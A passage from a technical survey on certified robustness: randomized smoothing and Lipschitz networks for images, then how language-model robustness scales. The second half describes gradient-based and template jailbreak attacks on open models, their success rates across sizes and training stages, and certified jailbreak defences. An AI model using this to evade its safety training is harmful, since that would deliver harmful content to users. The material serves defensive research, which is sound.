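| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
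| 1,000 | 99.31% | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 99.931% | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 99.9931% | 1.91 |

A hundred times as much computation increases the largest possible radius by only 55%. For an image whose top class gets 90% of the votes, the same increase in copies raises the radius from about 0.56 to 0.63, and no number of copies can raise it above 0.64.

Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each ImageNet image, which took 110 seconds per image on one GPU. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026) point out in *RRISE* that certifying all 50,000 test images at that rate would take more than 1,500 GPU-hours. Cohen and colleagues certified only 500, so their ImageNet results have a margin of error of about four percentage points.

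Getting an answer without a certificate takes much less computation. A prediction with 100 copies took 0.15 seconds. The classifier declined to answer when the vote was too close, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000. An attacker can exploit this by pushing the vote towards a tie, which makes the classifier decline to answer rather than give a different answer.

The 99.9% confidence applies to each image separately. If a program certified all 50,000 ImageNet test images, up to 50 of the certificates could be wrong on average.

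### Removing the noise first

Training a special network for each noise level is inconvenient, and it gives up the accuracy of the best ordinary classifiers. Denoised smoothing, which Salman and colleagues proposed in 2020, cleans each noisy copy of the image before an ordinary classifier labels it. The guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier in the theorem.

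Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022) used a diffusion model as the denoiser in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*. Diffusion models generate pictures by removing noise step by step, which they learn from images mixed with known amounts of noise. Carlini and colleagues picked the step whose noise level matched σ and combined a 552-million-parameter diffusion model with a 305-million-parameter classifier, without training either model. The table compares their ImageNet results with Cohen's and gives clean accuracy in brackets.

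| ℓ2 radius | Cohen and colleagues, 2019 | Carlini and colleagues, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% (67%) | 71.1% (82.8%) |
| 1 | 37% (57%) | 54.3% (77.1%) |
| 2 | 19% (57%) | 29.5% (60.0%) |
| 3 | 12% (44%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

The gain almost disappears at a radius of 3, where an earlier method that trained on noisy images certified 23.4%. Certifying large radii requires heavy noise, and Carlini and colleagues suspect that this noise causes the diffusion model to add details from another class.

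Their ImageNet classifier was trained on extra data, which may explain part of the improvement. On CIFAR-10, where they could separate the two effects, extra data accounts for little of the gain. A WideResNet and a diffusion model, both trained only on CIFAR-10, reached 63.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 after they briefly fine-tuned the WideResNet on denoised images. A transformer pretrained on a much larger dataset reached 65.5% after the same fine-tuning.

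Carlini and colleagues ran the diffusion model for one step instead of the hundreds it would use to generate a picture. One step leaves the picture blurry but mostly faithful. Running all the steps makes it sharper, but each step adds fresh noise and the model fills in details that were never there. A newer sampling method avoids this problem by adding no noise. At σ = 1 on CIFAR-10, it raised a WideResNet's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%. However, it ran the diffusion model 35 times for each image it denoised, and smoothing has to denoise thousands of noisy copies of every input.

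Diffusion denoisers are still hard to beat on accuracy. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) adapt the denoising to each input and report that this can improve both certified and clean accuracy on ImageNet. *Certified Robustness from Approximate Gaussian Mixture Structures in Pretrained Latent Spaces* (2026) instead uses the features of a pretrained network. This method is 9 to 12 times as fast as the leading diffusion methods on ImageNet, but less accurate.

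### Getting by with fewer copies

Most of the 100,000 copies are unnecessary if the user only wants to know whether an image is robust at one chosen radius. At σ = 0.5, certifying a radius of 0.5 requires p to be above 84.1%, and 40 copies are enough to establish that if they all receive the same label. But a program that checks after every copy and stops at the first favourable result has many chances to be wrong, so its true confidence would be below 99.9%.

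*Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) uses confidence bounds that stay valid however often the program checks them. One version works like a betting game that would be fair if the winning class received exactly 84.1% of the predictions on noisy copies of the image. In a fair game, the chance of ever multiplying the stake by 1,000 is at most 0.1%. If the stake grows that much, the program can rule out 84.1% as the true share and certify the image.

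On CIFAR-10, Voráček's method took about 530 noisy copies per image on average at a radius of 0.5, and about 2,100 to 2,200 at radii of 1.25 and 2. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021) introduced an earlier scheme that checks only at a few preset sample sizes and needed about 2,000 to 4,600. Voráček's method keeps the usual guarantee, so there is little reason to draw a fixed 100,000 copies for a yes-or-no question. Images whose true share is close to the threshold still need many copies.

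Park and colleagues train a second network to predict the vote from the unaltered image in one pass. They compare its predictions with real votes on held-out images and subtract a safety margin. The method, RRISE, certified nearly as many images as ordinary smoothing with 10,000 noisy copies of each image. On Tiny-ImageNet, the largest dataset tested, it certified some positive radius for 27.4% of images, compared with 28.0% for ordinary smoothing. RRISE has to process 50,000 to 100,000 images before it saves more computation than its preparation uses.

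These results use 75% confidence instead of the usual 99.9%. A more serious weakness is that the guarantee assumes new images resemble the held-out ones. Like NNV3's statistical mode, it therefore does not cover an attacker who searches for exceptions.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) calculates the effect of the noise with a formula that treats the network as linear near each image. It reports certification nearly ten times as fast, with much higher certified accuracy. For attacks measured by the sum of all changes (ℓ1), its certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 falls from 86.1% at a radius of 0.5 to 81.0% at a radius of 3, while ordinary smoothing with the same kind of noise falls from 69.8% to 29.2%. The small drop may mean that the approximation overestimates the radii, since real networks aren't linear. Attacking the certified images within their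 claimed radii would be a good check.

### Why the guarantee shrinks on large images

An ℓ2 radius of 1 allows a smaller uniform change on larger images. If an attacker changes all d values in an image by the same amount, that amount can be at most 1/√d. This is 4.6 of the 255 brightness levels on CIFAR-10, which has 3,072 values per image. On ImageNet, with 150,528 values, it is 0.66 levels, less than the smallest change an 8-bit image can store. The guarantee is still useful against attacks on part of the image. As Cohen and colleagues note, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 1 could alter 1,000 pixel values by 8 levels each.

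Smoothing therefore guarantees very little against the ℓ∞ attacks used in most of this field. Changing every pixel value in an ImageNet image by 4 levels moves the image an ℓ2 distance of 6.1, twice the largest radius in the table above. Even if the winning class had 99.9% of the votes, certifying that distance would require noise with σ of about 2, twice the range from black to white. For 8 levels, σ would have to be about 3.9 on ImageNet but only 0.56 on CIFAR-10.

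A better proof cannot fix this for Gaussian noise. For the version of the formula given above, Cohen and colleagues proved that any change longer than the certified radius flips the answer of some base classifier with the same votes. A method that uses only the votes therefore cannot certify a larger radius.

Other kinds of noise have the same limit. Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) proved in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* that, for a broad class of noise drawn independently for each value, the largest certifiable ℓ∞ radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020) allowed any noise in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*. They found that protecting every base classifier against changes of ε per value requires the typical noise in nearly every value to grow in proportion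 to ε√d.

Neither theorem rules out methods that use more information about the base classifier than its votes. The theorems also don't determine how much noise an image can tolerate, and Cohen and colleagues argue that larger images tolerate more. Averaging each 4-by-4 block of a 224-by-224 image gives a 56-by-56 image with a quarter of the noise. If the larger image contains no extra detail, it can tolerate four times the noise, and √d is also four times as large, so the two effects cancel. But ImageNet classifiers rely on fine detail, and researchers typically test them with the same σ values as on CIFAR-10, from 0.25 to 1.

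### Networks with a built-in limit

A Lipschitz network has a known limit on how fast its scores can change. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, describe how this limit gives a certificate. If the network's Lipschitz constant is at most L, no change with an ℓ2 length below R can alter the answer, where:

R = (highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 · L)

If L is 1 and a picture scores 2.0 for cat and 1.3 for dog, the lead is 0.7 and the radius is 0.7/√2, or about 0.5. The lead is divided by √2 because one attack can lower the cat score and raise the dog score at the same time. Both scores come from an ordinary pass through the network, so the certificate takes almost no extra computation.

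Smoothing also relies on a Lipschitz bound, but the bound comes from the added noise instead of the design of the network's layers. If p is now the vote share of one fixed label, Φ⁻¹(p) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ as a function of the image, whatever the base classifier. The label keeps its majority until Φ⁻¹(p) falls to zero, so the image must move a distance of at least σΦ⁻¹(p), with p measured at the original image, before the label can lose it.

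A large lead does not guarantee robustness if L is unknown. Brau and colleagues show a CIFAR-10 image on which an ordinary ResNet-56 had a lead of 10.2, yet the lead vanished within a distance of about 0.07. On the same image, a network with L = 1 certified a radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a lead of only about 0.34.

Multiplying the constants of all the layers gives an upper limit on the constant of the whole network. If each of 32 layers could stretch a difference by a factor of 1.5, the limit would be about 430,000 and every certified radius would be close to zero. Designers therefore keep each layer's constant at 1 or below. Layers that shrink differences are a problem too. If each layer shrank the difference between a cat and a dog by 10%, only about 3% would be left after 32 layers, and the lead would be tiny.

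Orthogonal matrices avoid both problems because they rotate or reflect their input without changing any distances. The activation functions also have to preserve distances reasonably well. ReLU sets every negative number to zero, so many Lipschitz networks instead use functions that sort pairs of numbers or take absolute values.

Keeping a matrix orthogonal during training is the hard part. One option is to add a penalty to the loss for deviating from orthogonality, but the matrix ends up only roughly orthogonal, so the certificate needs a separate estimate of L. Another is to train an unrestricted matrix and convert it into an orthogonal one at every step. This guarantees orthogonality but slows training, particularly for convolutions, which many methods handle by transforming each layer's signals to the frequency domain and back.

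Training also has to make the lead large, because an ordinary loss would produce valid certificates with tiny radii. The networks are therefore trained with a loss that penalizes leads below a minimum, usually √2 · L times the target radius. Adding generated images to the training data also helps, and Brau and colleagues cite gains of up to 8 percentage points in certified accuracy.

This approach doesn't work for standard transformers, because their attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant. Researchers have built modified versions with a finite constant, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

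### LipNeXt and two billion parameters

Until recently, most Lipschitz networks had fewer than 100 million parameters, and larger ones gained little from the extra size. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) trained a network with 2 billion parameters by removing two of the slowest parts of the computation.

The first change is to how LipNeXt updates its orthogonal matrices. Adding an ordinary update to an orthogonal matrix generally makes it no longer orthogonal, so LipNeXt multiplies the matrix by a small rotation. The exact rotation is the exponential of an update matrix A, an infinite series that begins I + A + A²/2. Large networks train with small updates, so the terms shrink quickly and stopping at the second, third or fourth power of A is usually accurate enough. The remaining errors build up, so once per epoch LipNeXt replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one.

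The other change removes convolutions. Hu and colleagues argue that a filter acting on a single channel preserves distances only if all it does is shift the picture and possibly reverse its sign. (This is true of the small filters that convolutional networks normally use, but their proof has a gap, and the claim fails for filters as wide as the picture. For example, a filter with weights ½, ½, ½ and −½ preserves distances on a row of four pixels that wraps around.) LipNeXt therefore shifts some channels by one position, a sixteenth of them in each of four directions, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Removing the shifts lowered clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 85.0% to 62.2%, and shifting every channel lowered it to 79.0%.

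Both changes work in 16-bit arithmetic, which modern GPUs run faster than the 32-bit arithmetic that the older LiResNet network needs. The 1-billion-parameter LipNeXt completed an epoch on ImageNet in 8.9 minutes on eight H100 GPUs. The earlier 86-million-parameter BRONet took 10.5 minutes because it relies on frequency calculations that need higher precision.

The table lists clean accuracy and then certified accuracy on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues trained a separate network for each radius. The smaller radius, 36/255, is about 0.14.

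| Network | Parameters | Generated images | Radius 36/255 | Radius 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51M | no | 45.6% / 35.0% | 18.8% / 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86M | no | 49.3% / 37.6% | not reported |
| BRONet | 86M | yes | 52.3% / 40.7% | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | no | 55.9% / 40.3% | 40.2% / 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | no | 57.0% / 41.2% | 41.0% / 22.4% |

At the smaller radius, the largest LipNeXt certifies only 0.5 points more than a BRONet that has about 23 times fewer parameters but was additionally trained on generated images. It leads the BRONet trained without those images by 3.6 points. Generated images might well help LipNeXt on ImageNet, but Hu and colleagues did not report results for that combination. On CIFAR-10, larger versions of LipNeXt began to lose certified accuracy through robust overfitting until the team added generated images.

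Hu and colleagues also varied width (the number of channels) and depth separately on 400 of the ImageNet classes at a radius of 1. Each column below covers a sixteenfold increase in parameters.

| Width, at 32 layers | Certified accuracy | Layers, at width 2,048 | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 22.9% | 8 | 22.4% |
| 1,456 | 24.5% | 16 | 24.7% |
| 2,048 | 26.2% | 32 | 26.2% |
| 2,896 | 28.2% | 64 | 26.9% |
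| 4,096 | 30.0% | 128 | 26.8% |

Each increase in width adds nearly two points, with no sign of levelling off, but doubling the width quadruples the parameters and adds only about 3.5 points. Extra depth helps little beyond about 32 layers, and going from 32 to 128 adds only 0.6 points. With the total fixed at 1 billion parameters, 32 layers was also the best depth.

### When a certificate is wrong

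A Lipschitz certificate is guaranteed to hold only if the program computes L correctly. Many programs estimate a layer's constant with power iteration, which approaches the true value from below, so stopping early makes L too small and the certified radius too large. Brau and colleagues describe how Tobler and others exploited flaws in one well-known certifier. It certified 98.42% of MNIST test images as robust at a radius of 1.58, although attacks within that radius made the network misclassify a large share of them. *Orthogonium* (Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues, 2026), which presents a code library for Lipschitz-constrained layers, also reports critical errors in existing implementations.

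LipNeXt avoids power iteration, but its certificate assumes exactly orthogonal matrices and exact arithmetic. If each of 32 layers stretched differences by 0.1%, the true Lipschitz constant L would be 1.03 and the radii about 3% too large. That would barely change the published scores, but it could make a certificate false for an image close to the limit. Checking the final matrices in higher precision and dividing the radii by a safe upper bound on L would correct this error and take little extra compute. Rounding errors during the forward pass would still need a separate allowance.

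### Segmentation and detection

Fischer, Baader and Vechev showed in 2021 that smoothing can be extended to segmentation by holding a separate vote for each pixel. A 224-by-224 picture has 50,176 pixels, so at 99.9% confidence per pixel, about 50 of the certificates could be wrong. Being 99.9% confident in all of them at once requires a much smaller chance of error per pixel, but this reduces the radius only from 1.23 to 1.05 when σ = 0.5 and all 1,000 copies agree. Pixels near the edges of objects are a bigger problem, because their votes are often split and the method then leaves them unlabeled.

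Lipschitz networks can certify each pixel in a single forward pass, using the gap between that pixel's top two class scores. Brau and colleagues cite recent work that applies this to medical images, where a doctor may need an outline quickly.

Object detectors also output the positions of boxes, which are numbers and so cannot be chosen by majority vote. In 2020, Chiang, Curry and colleagues proposed taking the median over the noisy copies instead. With σ = 0.5 and an attack of length up to 0.25, the new median must lie between the 31st and 69th percentiles of the original results. If those percentiles put the left edge of a box at pixels 40 and 46, no allowed attack can move the median edge outside that range. The method has to match boxes across thousands of noisy copies, which is difficult when the detector finds more boxes in some copies than in others. The certified changes are also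 far too small to cover the printed patches described earlier.

### Choosing between the two

The table compares the two leading examples at an ℓ2 radius of 1 on ImageNet.

| | Denoised smoothing (Carlini and colleagues) | Lipschitz network (LipNeXt, 2 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantee | 99.9% confidence per image | certain, apart from rounding errors |
| Training | none, if both models are available | from scratch, 17.8 minutes per epoch on eight H100 GPUs |
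| Passes per certificate | 10,000 | 1 |
| Clean accuracy | 77.1% | 41.0% |
| Certified accuracy | 54.3% | 22.4% |

Smoothing has much higher certified accuracy than LipNeXt. At a radius of 1 the gap is 31.9 percentage points, partly because the smoothed classifier was trained with extra data. Cohen's 2019 result used no extra data, and it still certified 37% of images at that radius with a ResNet-50, which has about 25 million parameters. The gap is similar at a radius of 36/255, where LipNeXt certifies 41.2%. Carlini's method certifies 71.1% at a radius of 0.5, and each of those certificates also covers the smaller radius, so the gap there is at least 29.9 points.

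LipNeXt and Carlini's method are closer on CIFAR-10, where LipNeXt was trained with generated images. LipNeXt, with 512 million parameters, reached 55.8% certified accuracy at a radius of 0.42, while Carlini's best result was 65.5% at the larger radius of 0.5.

Speed is the main reason to choose a Lipschitz network. Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds for denoising and classifying, with 32 images per batch. If that is the time for a whole batch, processing 10,000 noisy copies of an image takes about eight minutes, which is too slow to certify each frame from a car's camera. Voráček's early stopping would shorten this considerably for most images, but smoothing would still need thousands of times as many forward passes as a Lipschitz network.

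For decisions that can wait, such as reviewing a medical scan, smoothing is the better choice. A developer can also classify an image immediately using 100 noisy copies and run the full certification later, only when a wrong answer would have serious consequences.

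## How does robustness scale in language models?

Larger language models are not reliably harder to attack unless they have had some form of safety training. Adversarial training makes them much more robust, and it takes a smaller share of the original training compute for larger models. But in the main study of this question, the attacker gained at every model size when attacker and defender both doubled their compute. Robustness guarantees for text cover only small edits to the input or short responses to a single prompt.

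### What changes with text

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can change a pixel value slightly, such as from 120 to 121, but can only change a token by replacing it with a different one. Gradients can suggest which replacements might work, but the attacker then has to test them. Texts also vary in length, so an attack can add or remove tokens.

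Researchers have not agreed on what counts as a small change to a text. Adding the single word "not" can reverse the right answer, while adding a long string of nonsense at the end may leave it unchanged. Researchers therefore tend to fix the kind of change, such as adding a few tokens after the text, and measure how often the attack works.

For a classifier, the attack success rate is the share of correctly labelled inputs that the attack turns into errors. A spam filter with 98% clean accuracy and an attack success rate of 10% has a robust accuracy of about 88%. For a chatbot, the attack success rate is usually the share of harmful requests that the model answers under attack, as judged by another language model.

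### Counting the attacker's compute

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risk Under Pressure* that the success rate is 100% whether an attack succeeds on the first attempt or the tenth, so they count the FLOPs an attack uses. Running a model with N parameters on L tokens takes about 2NL FLOPs. An attack that reuses templates runs the target model once per attempt, while their gradient-based attack runs it more than a hundred times per step.

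The table gives their results for three sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of open models. A TFLOP is a trillion operations.

| Parameters | Gradient attack: TFLOPs to reach 50% success | Success after 10 steps | Template attack: TFLOPs to reach 50% success | Success after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 20 | 99% | 8.2 | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 | 81% | 13.4 | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 | 73% | 22.8 | 94% |

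From the smallest model to the largest, the compute needed rose 20-fold for the gradient attack but only 2.8-fold for the template attack. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that size protects well against attacks that need a lot of compute and poorly against those that need little. The success rates support this, but the compute figures are weaker evidence because the largest model has 15 times as many parameters as the smallest. Each run therefore takes 15 times as much compute, which explains most of the 20-fold rise.

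The 2.8-fold figure has a different problem, because it includes the compute used by the judge, an 8-billion-parameter model that checks every response. By the paper's formula, the smallest target needs only about 0.25 TFLOPs to generate a response, so nearly all of the 8.2 TFLOPs must have gone to the judge. The judge's compute doesn't depend on the target's size, and an attacker who reads the responses personally wouldn't need it.

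Training can matter more than size. Ehghaghi and colleagues tested Tulu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, at four successive stages of its training. The template attack always succeeded on the base model. Training on example answers cut the attack's success rate to 50%, but training on preferences between answers then raised it to 67%. The last stage, which rewarded the model for verifiably correct answers, raised it to 90%, and developers usually release the version from this stage.

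Safety training can also help against one attack and hurt against another. In a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, it lowered the success rate from 98% to 75% for an attack that rewrites the request in ordinary language, but raised it from 36% to 67% for the gradient attack. This is probably because the training used attacks written in ordinary language, which look nothing like the odd strings a gradient attack produces.

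All these success rates come from at most ten steps, so a more persistent attacker would probably do better.

### Model size with and without adversarial training

In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2025) ran the broadest study of how model size affects robustness. They turned ten models from the Pythia family into classifiers with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and also tested Qwen2.5 models with up to 14 billion. The tasks included spotting spam, judging whether a film review is positive and checking whether two passwords match. Classifiers make comparisons across sizes fairer because even the smallest one labels 98% of emails correctly, while a chatbot that small couldn't hold a conversation.

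Without adversarial training, the effect of model size depended on the task. On film reviews, a gradient-based attack succeeded nearly 100% of the time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to fool than one with 124 million. Size made no difference when the task was picking the longer of two words.

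In a test of refusing harmful requests, each Qwen2.5 model resisted attacks better than the next smaller one. But these models had already gone through safety training, and Howe and colleagues suspect that larger models learn more from it.

More attack compute, by contrast, raised the success rate smoothly for every model. Howe and colleagues describe the trend with a formula for the odds of success, which are the success rate divided by the failure rate:

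odds of success = c · (attack compute)^a

Here c and a are constants fitted for each model and task. Suppose a is 0.5 and an attack succeeds 1% of the time. With 100 times the compute, the odds of success grow tenfold and the success rate reaches about 9%. Larger models often had a smaller a, so extra compute helped the attacker less.

In each round of adversarial training, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 training examples, added the attacked versions to a growing pool and trained on 1,000 clean and attacked texts. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from over 90% to below 20%, and further rounds cut it to below 5%. Larger models needed fewer rounds but more total compute, because each round took more.

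Clean accuracy stayed the same or improved, unlike in most of the image classifiers described earlier. This may be because a string of odd tokens at the end of an email is easy to tell apart from ordinary text, so the model can learn to ignore it without losing useful information.

If so, the robustness should be narrow, and the transfer tests partly support this. After training on strings at the end of the text, larger models also resisted strings inserted 90% of the way through, while some smaller models improved little. No model reliably resisted strings at the beginning.

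### Does attack or defence gain more from compute?

Howe and colleagues then measured how much compute an attacker needs to succeed 2% of the time after different amounts of adversarial training. When attack compute is plotted against adversarial training compute on logarithmic axes, the slope is below 1 for every model size. With a slope of 0.5, for example, doubling the training compute means the attacker needs only 1.4 times as much compute, so an attacker who also doubles their compute has more than enough to keep the same success rate.

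This compares how fast each side's compute grows, not the total each side uses. The defender runs adversarial training once, while the attacker uses compute on every text. The first gains from defence can also take very little compute. In spam detection, adversarial training with 0.001% of a Pythia model's pretraining compute cut the success rate of one attack from 50% to under 10%.

The attacker's advantage also shrank as models grew. When training compute was the same fraction of pretraining compute, larger models took more compute to attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that defence could eventually require less compute than attack if this trend continues, but this extrapolates well beyond their largest model.

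Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, looked at the same training runs from another angle. The analysis used the data that Howe and colleagues had released for eight Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, and Canale registered the method before examining the outcomes. It asked how much defence compute each model needs before a gradient attack of 128 steps succeeds at most 10% of the time, with clean accuracy within two points of its starting value. On spam, the answer was:

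defence compute ∝ N^0.60

The 95% interval for the exponent is 0.42 to 0.78. Pretraining compute grows in proportion to N, because every Pythia model was trained on the same 300 billion tokens. Across the eight sizes, pretraining compute therefore rose about 340-fold, while defence compute rose only about 33-fold. Defence compute fell from about 0.3% to 0.03% of pretraining compute.

Both results can hold because Howe and colleagues scale up the attack along with the defence, while Canale fixes the attack at 128 steps. As models grow, defending them against a fixed attack can take a smaller share of their training compute, even while an attacker who keeps adding steps still gains on the defender. Canale's result also fits the shrinking advantage that Howe and colleagues saw, but it is not independent confirmation because of the shared data.

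Three other tasks gave exponents from 0.35 to 0.49. The exponent may be too low because the training recipe changed with model size. The smallest models trained for 60 rounds against attacks that strengthened slowly, and the largest for 5. Small models may therefore have wasted compute on weak attacks, which would make the growth with size look slower than it is. The four smallest models shared one recipe, but their exponent of 0.25 has an interval from −0.37 to 0.87, which is too wide to show whether the recipe changes lowered the estimate.

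The exponent also depends on the attack used in training. When the models were trained against random strings instead, the gradient attack still succeeded at least 15% of the time at every size, so none reached the 10% target.

### Extra computation at answer time

Reasoning for longer before answering helps little against attacked images unless training has already made the model robust. In the OpenAI tests that McDonald and colleagues cite, longer reasoning pushed the success rate of many text attacks towards zero, but it helped much less against attacks that used gradients. McDonald and colleagues propose that this is because extra computation helps more when the parts of an attacked input resemble the model's training data. A model can't use its instructions to resist an attack that has already stopped it from understanding the input.

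They tested this on the three versions of LLaVA described earlier. PGD altered a picture to make the model name the wrong shape, colour or texture. The defence prompt described the object correctly and told the model to trust the description over the picture. They repeated the description as a crude way to use more compute. The table gives the average number of PGD steps before the attack succeeded, out of a maximum of 100.

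| Image encoder | Perturbation budget | No description | One copy | Five copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary CLIP | 16/255 | 5.7 | 7.2 | 7.0 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 16/255 | 18.8 | 24.7 | 27.2 |
| ordinary CLIP | 64/255 | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| FARE, trained at 2/255 | 64/255 | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Delta2, trained at 8/255 | 64/255 | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The pattern fits the hypothesis, since the most robust model gained the most and FARE gained more at the smaller budget, which is closer to the one used in its training. But most of Delta2's gain came from the first copy, which gave the model the right answer as well as more text to process. The four extra copies added 12 steps, but this gain is uncertain because each average has a standard error of 8 to 10 steps. FARE's gain at 16/255 is similarly uncertain.

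A second test used 200 attacked photographs and let the models reason before choosing a label. Reasoning raised accuracy from 62% to 73% for Delta2, from 56% to 65.5% for FARE and from 38% to 44.5% for the ordinary model. McDonald and colleagues report only the first two gains as statistically significant, but FARE's gain exceeded the ordinary model's by just six photographs.

Results from two much larger models without adversarial training are more convincing evidence. Reasoning raised the accuracy of a 72-billion-parameter model by 10.5 points on clean photographs but only 5 on attacked ones. For a 90-billion-parameter model, the gains were 5 points and 0.5, so size alone did not make reasoning an effective defence in either model.

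These experiments all used attacks on images, so the hypothesis is untested for attacks on text. If it holds for text, it would explain why reasoning helps more against attacks in ordinary language than against odd strings of tokens. McDonald and colleagues also cite work in which longer reasoning increased the risk when attackers could read the reasoning or the model acted on its own.

### Certificates against changed words

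Randomised smoothing can provide guarantees for text, but Gaussian noise cannot be added to words, so researchers vary the text itself. *CluCERT* (2025) masks random words and replaces them with similar ones, then takes a vote over the model's outputs for many versions. The winning output can stay the same when a few words are changed.

*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense that hides most of the user's tokens. The model sees many copies of a prompt, each showing a different random selection of its tokens, and votes on whether to refuse. An attacker can't affect the vote on a copy that contains none of the tokens they changed.

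Suppose a prompt has 100 tokens, each copy shows 10 of them, and the attacker replaces 3. The chance that a copy contains none of the replaced tokens is:

P = C(97, 10) / C(100, 10) ≈ 0.73

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k tokens from n. At most 27% of the copies can change their vote, so a decision with 80% of the votes keeps at least 52% and does not change. In general, a decision with vote share p is safe if p − (1 − P) is more than one half.

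Cheng and colleagues give a weaker condition, equivalent to p > 1 − P, which cannot be right. If P were 0.5, it would certify any majority, even though the votes of half the copies could change. Certificates based on it may therefore be false.

The correct condition certifies only small changes. If each copy shows the model 10 of a request's 100 tokens, even a unanimous vote certifies at most 6 replacements. The gradient attack in Ehghaghi's tests adds 20 tokens. Covering that many replacements would require showing the model at most 3 tokens per copy, and few requests are recognisable from 3 tokens.

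Cheng and colleagues also train Llama-3, an open model, on prompts with missing tokens. They report that this training and the voting together cut the success rate of gradient-based attacks from 84.2% to 1.2%. The faulty condition doesn't affect that result, but the result covers only the attacks they tested and doesn't guarantee robustness to others.

*AdaptDel* (Huang, Ohrimenko and colleagues, 2025) certifies classifiers against inserted and deleted tokens as well as replaced ones. It makes copies of each input and deletes random tokens from each copy, because deleting an inserted word can turn the attacked text back into a version of the original. Longer texts can lose a larger share of their tokens and stay recognisable, so the method deletes a larger share from them. Each input needs 1,000 copies for a prediction and 4,000 more for a certificate.

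Clean accuracy was at most two points lower than with earlier methods, and the average number of certified edits was more than 50% higher. Huang and colleagues also report that the certificates cover up to 10^30 times as many texts. A 10^30-fold increase amounts to about five more edits, because with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens and a 200-token text, each extra edit multiplies the number of possible texts by roughly a million.

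They tested RoBERTa, an older language model, on tasks such as detecting spam and unreliable news. They acknowledge that the number of edits is only a rough measure of whether a text keeps its meaning. If an attacker inserts "not" into a film review, a certificate may guarantee that the classifier still gives its original answer, even though that answer is now wrong.

### Bounds on a model's responses

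Certificates for classifiers are hard to apply to chatbots, which sample each token from a probability distribution. The same prompt can produce a harmless response nine times and a harmful one the tenth. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh et al., 2025) calculates guaranteed bounds on the probability that a response to a given prompt has a chosen property, such as containing no toxic language.

With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^160 possible responses of 32 tokens, far too many to check. BEAVER builds a tree of partial responses and always extends the most probable unfinished one. A separate program checks each complete response. If BEAVER has found acceptable responses with a total probability of 55% and unacceptable ones with 15%, the probability of an acceptable response lies between 55% and 85%, because the remaining 30% belongs to responses it has not yet classified. As in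 branch and bound, the bounds hold whenever the search stops.

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five open models with 4 billion to 70 billion parameters, mostly on adversarial prompts. They called a prompt safe if acceptable responses had a total probability of at least 90%, and risky otherwise. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3, they used 300 prompts designed to draw out toxic language. BEAVER proved 279 of these risky and one safe, and left 20 undecided. A method that samples responses proved 34 risky.

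More prompts were provably risky for the Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters (93) than for the one with 4 billion (54). The models also differ in training, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size.

BEAVER took about two minutes per prompt. It processed 32 prompts at once and finished all 300 in under 25 minutes on one H100 GPU, or two H100s for the largest model. Its tree took up only about 5 MB of memory.

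However, the responses were short, at most 16 tokens in a test of leaked email addresses and 32 in the other tests. The number of likely partial responses grows quickly with length, so answers of several hundred tokens would be much harder to bound. The method also needs the model's token probabilities, which outsiders often can't get for commercial models.

BEAVER's guarantee covers every response to one exact prompt, while Cheng's and Huang's methods aim to cover nearby prompts for a single yes-or-no decision or label. BEAVER's bounds don't apply if an attacker rewords the request, so each new wording needs its own run. Wadhwa and colleagues partly address this by sampling from a large set of adversarial prompts. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in their email-address set were risky for every model. Like NNV3's statistical mode, this estimate doesn't cover an attacker who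 searches for the worst case.
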